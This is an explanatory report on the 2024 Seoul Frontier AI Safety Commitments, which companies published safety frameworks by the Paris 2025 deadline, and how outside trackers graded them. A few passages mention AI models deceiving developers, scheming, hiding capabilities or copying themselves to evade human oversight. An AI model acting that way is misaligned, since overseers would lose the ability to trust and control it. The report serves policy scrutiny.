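# The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul Summit and What the Companies Did About Them

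## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary promises about how companies should handle the most serious risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the first day of an international summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, announced the agreement. Four more companies joined in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to explain how the company assesses and manages severe risks from its models, and to state the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The commitments are not legally binding, so the companies are "signatories"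 only in a loose sense.

### The summits and the first frameworks

Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed there that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

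The Seoul meeting of 21 and 22 May 2024 was smaller. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers in person on the second, and the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Critics complained that this diluted the focus on safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the complaint has "some merit". France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 and was the deadline for the frameworks. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics there.

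Such frameworks go back to September 2023. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had been advising companies on "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that in such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

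Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted a policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). Its safety levels are loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In its announcement, Anthropic put the models of the day at AI Safety Level 2. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show low-level autonomy, and it requires much stricter security and testing. If models reach a level before the safeguards for it are ready, Anthropic must pause scaling or delay deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable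 part of the policy.

The British government adopted the same idea under the name "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, described in the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (October 2023), firms would decide in advance which risks to watch for, whom to notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work. Before the Bletchley summit, officials asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, with capability scaling first on the list. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes answers from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which later joined the Seoul commitments.

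Two of the companies wrote full frameworks in the months between the summits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* came in December 2023, and *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as structurally similar to the ARC Evals outline. Under the framework, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk scored "medium" or lower after mitigations (measures that reduce risk), and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit.

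The other thirteen companies had nothing comparable. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, summarized the pledge: "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies." All sixteen companies had now promised to do by a fixed date what three had already done on their own.

### The signatories

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the original sixteen. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the government added more organisations to its page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them the same day.

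| Headquarters | Agreed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The additions took the number of Chinese companies on the list from one to three. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose app had just sent NVIDIA's share price down, is not among them. The list also includes companies that were not leading model developers. NVIDIA mainly designs chips, and several others had never come close to building the strongest models.

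### The eight paragraphs

The promises are grouped under three "outcomes": managing risk (paragraphs I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII). A list of existing good practices that the companies affirm comes first, including red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weak points, and protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The British government presented the agreement as building on earlier pledges, including the voluntary commitments the White House collected from American firms in 2023. The new part begins with the numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, reproduces in full.

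**I. Assessing risk.** The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life. They will always do this before deployment, and "as appropriate" before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which they develop and deploy it, and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider the results of internal and external tests, again as appropriate.

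**II. Thresholds.** The companies will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will check whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if not, how close it is. They should set the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and in line with relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

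**III. Mitigations.** The companies will describe how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds. The text's two examples are changes to a system's behavior and robust security for unreleased model weights.

**IV. Halting.** Each company will write down in advance what it will do if a model's risks reach a threshold. It may develop and deploy the model further only if it assesses that the risk left after mitigations would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The word "develop" matters because a promise covering only deployment would let a company keep training a dangerous model and using it in-house, as long as it withheld the model from customers.

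In Commitment V, the companies promised to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four, to monitor whether their mitigations are still adequate, and to contribute to and take account of emerging standards and science.

**VI. Accountability.** The companies will keep the commitments in paragraphs I to V. To do so, they will set up internal governance, review it continuously, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

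**VII. Transparency.** The companies will tell the public how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Where appropriate, they should still give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the information they cannot publish.

**VIII. Outsiders.** The companies will explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. As the forum post pointed out, this is only a promise to explain. A company that involves no outsiders in these assessments can keep the promise by saying so.

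### Definitions, qualifiers and gaps

The companies define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Every reference to a model in the commitments means a frontier model. The Bletchley Declaration was broader because it also covered relevant narrow AI that could cause harm. A specialised system for designing proteins could fall under the Bletchley wording but probably not under the Seoul wording. The Seoul definition is also relative, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. A company that trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models and that most of the promises do not yet apply to it.

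A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For most signatories that is the United States, for Zhipu.ai it is China, and for G42 it is the United Arab Emirates. Britain did much to bring about the agreement, but none of the twenty companies has its headquarters there, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from its American parent. The companies are therefore expected to consult governments with different interests about thresholds, and only "as appropriate".

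Under a note on thresholds, companies may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting of use or other factors. Most of the early frameworks used capability thresholds, which describe a dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One of Google DeepMind's, quoted in the forum post, is a model "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" on computer systems. A threshold based on a risk estimate would be something like a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. The note ends with a condition that applies to every kind of threshold: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A promise to avoid unacceptable harm would not meet this condition, because nobody could tell when the company had broken it. The note doesn't specify whether outsiders should be able to make the assessment or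 only the company.

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs but not in paragraph IV, so the promise to halt has the firmest wording. But that promise depends on the company setting the threshold, measuring its own model against it, and judging whether its own mitigations are enough. The commitments use "will" for the basic duties but "should" for much of what would make thresholds trustworthy (outside input, an explanation, and worked examples). The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they give their reasons in public.

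No body monitors compliance, and the agreement sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. It also sets no common threshold, so each of the sixteen companies could choose a different one and still comply. An outsider can check whether a framework exists and what it contains without any company's help, but little else.

The forum post also noted two substantive gaps. The commitments contain nothing specific on alignment or on scheming, where a model pursues its own aims and hides them from its developers. They also contain nothing specific on internal deployment, although much of the danger might come from a company using its own AI to do AI research.

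### What governments and other companies agreed the same week

Three other documents came out of Seoul with similar names, and the differences matter for who promised what.

The Seoul Declaration is a statement on international AI cooperation in general by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. In the Australian Government's version, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which is about the weakest acknowledgment in diplomatic language. An annex contains a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science, including among the national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments were setting up to study and test advanced models.

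The Seoul Ministerial Statement followed on 22 May, backed by 27 countries and the European Union. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without mitigation. They said a model could pose such a risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without permission.

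The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement itself sets out only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. China took part in the ministers' discussions but is not listed as a signatory. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai promised to set thresholds with input from its home government, which had not joined the effort to agree on shared ones.

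The Seoul AI Business Pledge, also made on 22 May, is the easiest to confuse with the commitments because it also came from companies. Fourteen firms joined at first, and Cisco followed in August 2024. Eight of the fourteen (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung) had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before. In the text held by "The World and Japan" Database, *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), the companies promise responsible development, support for small firms, training for young people and services for vulnerable groups, but they set no risk thresholds and do not promise to halt anything.

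### First reactions

Most of the comments that the British government chose to print beside its announcement were favourable. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who was leading the international scientific report on AI safety, particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks. He added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, similarly thought the agreement would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Beth Barnes of METR was glad that so many parties had agreed to set "red lines", although each company had agreed only to set its own.

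The executives seem to have understood the agreement differently. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. Aidan Gomez of Cohere listed the most pressing concerns as misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop, which are very different from the severe risks the frameworks were supposed to address. Nick Clegg of Meta spoke mostly about open models and did not mention thresholds.

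The forum post raised a more practical concern. It called the pledge possibly the best commitment one could hope for short of all the companies adopting one specific policy, but observed that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, so they might not notice if a company wrote a basically meaningless one. The post cited OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4o and said it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework, without publishing the evaluations or the scorecard it had promised.

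At the previous summit, at Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give that access. Computer Weekly, a British trade publication, raised this with the British technology ministry and asked whether voluntary commitments were enough and when mandatory ones would come. According to its article *AI Seoul Summit*, a spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

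## Which companies published a framework by the Paris deadline

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework, counting a draft from xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs when they signed, and the other seven published theirs in the nine months after Seoul. By December 2025 the total was twelve of twenty, because Magic and NVIDIA, which signed three days before the summit, also had frameworks. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had each published something, but METR does not count either document as a framework.

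The commitments set the deadline in their opening sentence, before the eight numbered paragraphs. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies undertake to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. The sentence doesn't say whether a draft is enough or who decides if a document qualifies, so the number of companies that met the deadline depends partly on who is counting.

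### The roll call

METR published a list of the companies' policies on 8 February 2025, two days before the deadline. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has eleven entries, including Magic's policy and xAI's draft. Ten months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve. The most recent check of individual companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. It graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

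| Company | Document | First public | Public on 10 February 2025? | In December 2025? | In 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Yes | Yes (version 2.2) | Yes (version 3.4) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes (beta) | Yes (version 2) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Yes | Yes (version 3.0) | Yes |
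| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Between the summits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Between the summits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Between the summits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Between the summits | Yes | Yes | Yes (now the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Between the summits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
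| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Between the summits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Between the summits | Draft only | Yes | Yes |
| Magic (joined 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy | By February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA (joined 2025) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By December 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | By early 2025 | No framework | No framework | No framework |
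| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | By early 2025 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Inflection AI | None | | No | No | No |
| Mistral AI | None | | No | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | No | No | No |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | | No | No | No |
| MiniMax (joined 2025) | None | | No | No | No |
| 01.AI (joined 2025) | None | | No | No | No |

The seven companies that wrote a framework between the summits were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. In August 2024, METR's first comparison of such policies covered only the three older frameworks. In November, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, held a conference on the commitments. Companies shared detailed updates on their frameworks there, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a GovAI article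 by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues from the month before Paris.

After the deadline, publication almost stopped. NVIDIA published the only new framework between the early version of METR's list and December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) also covers twelve developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, June 2026) still put the number of signatories in default at eight of twenty. That figure relies on METR's list rather than a new count, but the Future of Life Institute separately checked Mistral and Zhipu and found no published framework at either.

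The timing suggests that the deadline prompted some companies to publish. The number of the original sixteen with a framework rose from three to ten in the nine months before Paris and did not change in the following ten months. Companies that missed the deadline had no later one to meet, and the late joiners never had a realistic one, since they signed on a Friday and the summit began the following Monday.

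### Why one tracker counted ten failures

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog group, announced that ten of the sixteen signatories had fallen short. On METR's list, ten of the sixteen had published a framework. Both figures are right, but they give very different impressions of how the companies did.

METR's list records whether a document exists. The Midas Project asked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, which is a much harder test. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the breakdown from the group's Seoul Commitment Tracker:

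- six companies had fully met the commitments
- four had partially complied
- six had fallen short

The four partial cases can be counted with the first group, which gives ten companies with something to show, or with the last group, which gives ten failures. Both totals are ten because the first and last groups happen to have six companies each.

The press release names Meta, xAI and Mistral among the failures. Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft, while Mistral had published nothing, so the headline number groups companies with different records. The tracker's grades did separate the companies, with six receiving an F and none receiving better than a B-. The release does not list the six, but the number matches the six original signatories for which METR also lists no framework, including IBM and Samsung.

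METR's count is the better guide to who met the deadline, but it is generous. METR warns that including a document does not mean endorsing its substance, and some of the twelve leave out central parts of what the companies promised. When METR compared them in December 2025, it found capability thresholds in only nine. The documents from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. The commitments allow other kinds of threshold, so this alone does not prove a breach, but a company can be counted as having published a framework without having written the kind most people had in mind in May 2024.

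### The doubtful entries

**IBM** summarised its existing AI governance practices. METR mentions the summary below its list and adds that IBM has not published a safety framework for managing severe AI risks. The pledge was about severe risks, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon. A company's ordinary governance may be good at catching biased or unreliable products and still contain no plan for those risks.

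**Samsung** published an "on-device AI Safety Framework". On-device AI runs on the phone or appliance itself instead of in a data centre, which limits how large the model can be. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a model that fits on a phone is unlikely to be among them. METR doesn't say why it left Samsung out of the main list, but the obvious reason is that the framework covers only these smaller models. Still, Samsung did write a safety framework, and if it considers only on-device models relevant, the framework arguably covers all the models it needs to. If IBM's and Samsung's documents both count, four of the original sixteen companies still published nothing.

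**xAI** had published only a draft framework by the deadline. If the draft is excluded, the count for the original sixteen companies falls to nine. The final version came in August 2025, six months late. The word "draft" alone should not decide whether it counts, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still labeled "beta" on METR's early list. However, OpenAI had been saying since the previous spring that it evaluated its models under that beta, and a framework that a company says it already applies fulfills the pledge better than a proposed one.

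The early version of METR's list put **NVIDIA** among the companies without a framework, but by December NVIDIA had published its Frontier AI Risk Assessment. No other company on the list changed category. The risks the document covers include cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and unlawful discrimination on a large scale. METR observes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's documents emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe.

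Cohere is harder to classify, although it published on time and trackers rarely treat its entry as disputed. METR's comparison lists the threats in its framework as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Some of these harms are grave, but they are quite different from the severe risks that the other frameworks describe. If the list strictly requires a framework "focused on severe risks", Cohere's belongs on it less clearly than NVIDIA's, which was published later.

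### The companies that published nothing

METR and The Midas Project record no explanation from any of the six companies without a framework. The pledge defines frontier AI relative to the most advanced models, so a company that trails the leaders could explain the omission by saying that it has no frontier models. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, might both argue this.

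Being behind the frontier would not be a very good reason for failing to publish. The companies promised to publish by a certain date, and they presumably knew in May 2024 how their models compared with the best. Naver, Cohere and Magic published frameworks, though they do not lead the field either. METR has written a sample document for this situation, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, and offers to help companies that are working on a policy. A company behind the frontier could have published a short framework explaining what it would do if it caught up.

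Mistral is the most conspicuous of the six because it is Europe's best-known model developer and the deadline fell at a summit in its home city. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Mistral publish a full framework and says its leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk. If that description is fair, the company may not believe in the problem a framework is meant to address, although that would make its decision to sign hard to explain.

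Mistral has since taken on a duty close to what the companies promised in Seoul by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary guidelines from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the code commits developers of models with "systemic risk" to establish a Safety and Security Framework before they put such a model on the market. The framework should sort risks into tiers based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what current models can do.

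Signing the European code does not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish a framework, because a company can meet the code's duty to establish one without making the full text public. Mistral may have written a framework for regulators that outsiders have never seen. In July 2026 the institute still listed Mistral as a signatory of both agreements whose framework was "not published". Meta declined to sign the European code but had published its framework in time for Paris.

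Mistral passed up another chance to describe its practices publicly. On 7 February 2025, the day the four late companies joined the Seoul commitments, the OECD opened a reporting tool for developers that follow the G7's code of conduct on AI. Companies answer a long questionnaire about risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. MLex reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google supported the tool. The institute found submissions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from Mistral, Meta or xAI.

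### The Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) has published a framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that all three had still not met the commitment after the second round of Chinese industry commitments in July 2025, and that compliance outside China was also patchy. Five of the eight signatories without an accepted framework are not Chinese.

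The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) lists Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's list contradicted this a month later, and the institute changed the entry to "not published" in its 2026 index and urged the company to publish a framework. The institute gathers some of its evidence through questionnaires to companies, which may explain the earlier entry. No tracker has pointed to a document, so the later entry is safer to use.

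The Chinese companies did make safety promises at home. On 24 December 2024, seventeen firms endorsed AI Safety Commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to the state. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments were among them, as were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based social enterprise, the firms promised to fund dedicated safety teams and to test their models rigorously, including by red-teaming. They also promised better security for data and infrastructure, more transparency, and research on the safety of advanced systems.

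Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Seoul and Chinese texts for the Carnegie Endowment and found similar and sometimes identical language. He thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese version has more on data security and includes a line on open-source models, where Chinese firms are especially competitive. It leaves out the central Seoul commitments, which are to set red lines and to plan for what happens when a model reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI and would not overregulate it.

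The domestic commitments cannot stand in for a Seoul framework, because a company could keep all of them without saying what risk it would refuse to accept. But unlike the Seoul commitments, they came with a follow-up. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out their promises, including details of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Concordia AI read this follow-up as a sign of serious intent, but noted that the commitments were not enforceable.

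Singer adds that recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese developers therefore have reason to take such a request seriously, to treat an industry pledge as an early sign of regulation, and to put a domestic pledge ahead of one made to the British and South Korean governments. This would explain some of the silence, though none of the three companies has publicly said so.

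In July 2025, the alliance's signatories added a promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI systems in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five new companies signed this version, but DeepSeek did not take part in the second round. In the same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that is much more like the Western documents. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, and the framework specifies benchmarks to test for this.

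A state-backed laboratory wrote red lines into the Shanghai framework, which is some evidence against the idea that they are politically impossible in China. But the laboratory is not a Seoul signatory, and the framework is a model for developers to adopt. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could have adopted or adapted it, which would have spared a company worried about cost or expertise much of the work of writing its own.

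The Future of Life Institute criticises Zhipu for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which reviewers called "complete passivity". Zhipu's failure to publish thresholds of its own is hard to reconcile with a public statement that its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in October 2025. The statement calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute found no corporate leader at the other eight companies in its index who had signed it.

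### What happened in Paris

Before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues at GovAI hoped governments would use the summit series as "the definitive global forum" for tracking the Seoul commitments. They wanted companies to update attendees on their frameworks, so that regular public scrutiny would make them keep their promises. They also hoped more Chinese firms would sign, such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. None of those three did, but MiniMax and 01.AI signed. MLex asked the British technology ministry about the new signatories and got no reply.

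The French hosts had other priorities. They placed safety within a broader theme called "trust in AI", and the official programme had little room for the frameworks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that presentations on company safety frameworks took place in hotels around Paris, in sessions the participating organisations had arranged in a hurry. Discussion of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, took place in a back room.

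The main stage at the Paris summit was devoted to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. More than sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain, which had done the most to obtain the Seoul commitments, objected to the statement's weak treatment of national security, among other things.

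Neither RUSI's account nor Concordia AI's mentions a government review of the frameworks, and it is hard to see when one could have happened. Several of the frameworks were new, and no official body was responsible for comparing them with the eight paragraphs of the commitments. Governments may have read them in private. Britain's AI Safety Institute had followed the drafting closely and co-hosted the November conference, so its staff almost certainly looked at the results. Any conclusion they reached about which companies had kept the promise was not part of the summit's public proceedings.

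Ó hÉigeartaigh afterwards advised no longer relying on the summits for this purpose. He thought it would be a mistake to try to steer the next one, due in India in February 2026, back to the aims of Bletchley, and that extreme risks needed separate channels that closely involved technical and security experts. He may well be right about diplomacy, but this approach left the Seoul companies without an occasion when anyone would ask them for the missing documents. The update history of the UK government's page on the commitments shows no change after the four late signatories were added.

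## How outside trackers graded the frameworks

There was no official verdict on the frameworks, but four outside groups graded them. All four ranked Anthropic first, though none gave it a high grade. It got a B- from The Midas Project, a C+ from the Future of Life Institute, 34% from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and 27% from AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman. The trackers disagree about the other companies, sometimes widely, mostly because each tracker grades different things.

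### The Midas Project's report card

The Seoul Commitment Tracker went online on the day of the deadline and covers all sixteen original signatories. Its creator described the grades as a single, opinionated assessment of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. He or she asked readers not to take them too seriously. The press release that followed gives only one company's grade, Anthropic's B-, which was the highest, and doesn't set out a marking scheme.

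According to ITU's account of the tracker, even the six companies that had fully met the commitments got no more than a B-. A framework can contain every part the companies promised and still be vague. The Midas Project found that the risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It also credited many of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act on their own, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

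These grades are the earliest and least explained of the four sets. They are a useful record of how a critical reader saw the frameworks in the week they were due, but several companies have since rewritten theirs.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI did the most detailed grading. Its researchers scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and wrote more than 100,000 words to justify the scores.

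Two earlier papers, both from 2024, had proposed criteria for grading the frameworks, but neither graded any company. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung outlined a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and Titus suggested nine criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't specify which practices would satisfy them. SaferAI therefore broke its own criteria into checklists of specific things a framework should contain.

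The criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, which combines emerging AI practice with older practice from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Siméon Campos works at SaferAI and is also an author of the scoring paper, so the organisation is marking companies against a standard that its own staff helped to write. The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each counts for a quarter of the total:

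- **Risk identification:** whether the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how a model could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it states how much risk it will accept and turns that into something it can measure.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards it will use, whether it specifies them in advance and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who checks them and what the public gets to know.

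A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 10% if it barely does. The other possible scores are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The steps are smaller at the bottom because telling a token mention from no mention takes more precision. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies.

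| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
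| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **16%** | **17%** | **21%** | **20%** | **18%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **47%** | **39%** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** |

A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the four dimensions, which have equal weight. Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 average 34.25, which rounds to 34. Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less overall, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension.

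Low scores for risk identification, for example, reflect how few kinds of danger the companies watch for. Most watch for two to four, usually chosen from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI scored highest for classifying known risks, at 63%, because it splits the danger of autonomous models into narrower ones, such as a model hiding what it can do. Google DeepMind came second with 43% and was the only company to cover all four areas.

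Few companies explain why they leave some risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. Cohere does give a reason that outsiders can dispute. It says it excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating models because research on how likely they are is still immature.

None of the twelve scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Meta had the best score for risk modeling, 41%, because it writes out scenarios. In one, a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. But no company says how probable or severe its scenarios are, so readers can't tell which ones worry the company most.

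### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each of the 65 criteria. With the usual weights, the result is 54%, which SaferAI calls the "peer ceiling". This is three times the median.

A company that only matched the highest-scoring framework in each dimension would average 37.5%, based on OpenAI's 32% and 28% and Anthropic's 41% and 49%. The ceiling is more than sixteen points higher because the good provisions are scattered across frameworks, and even the leaders lack some that a rival has already put in writing.

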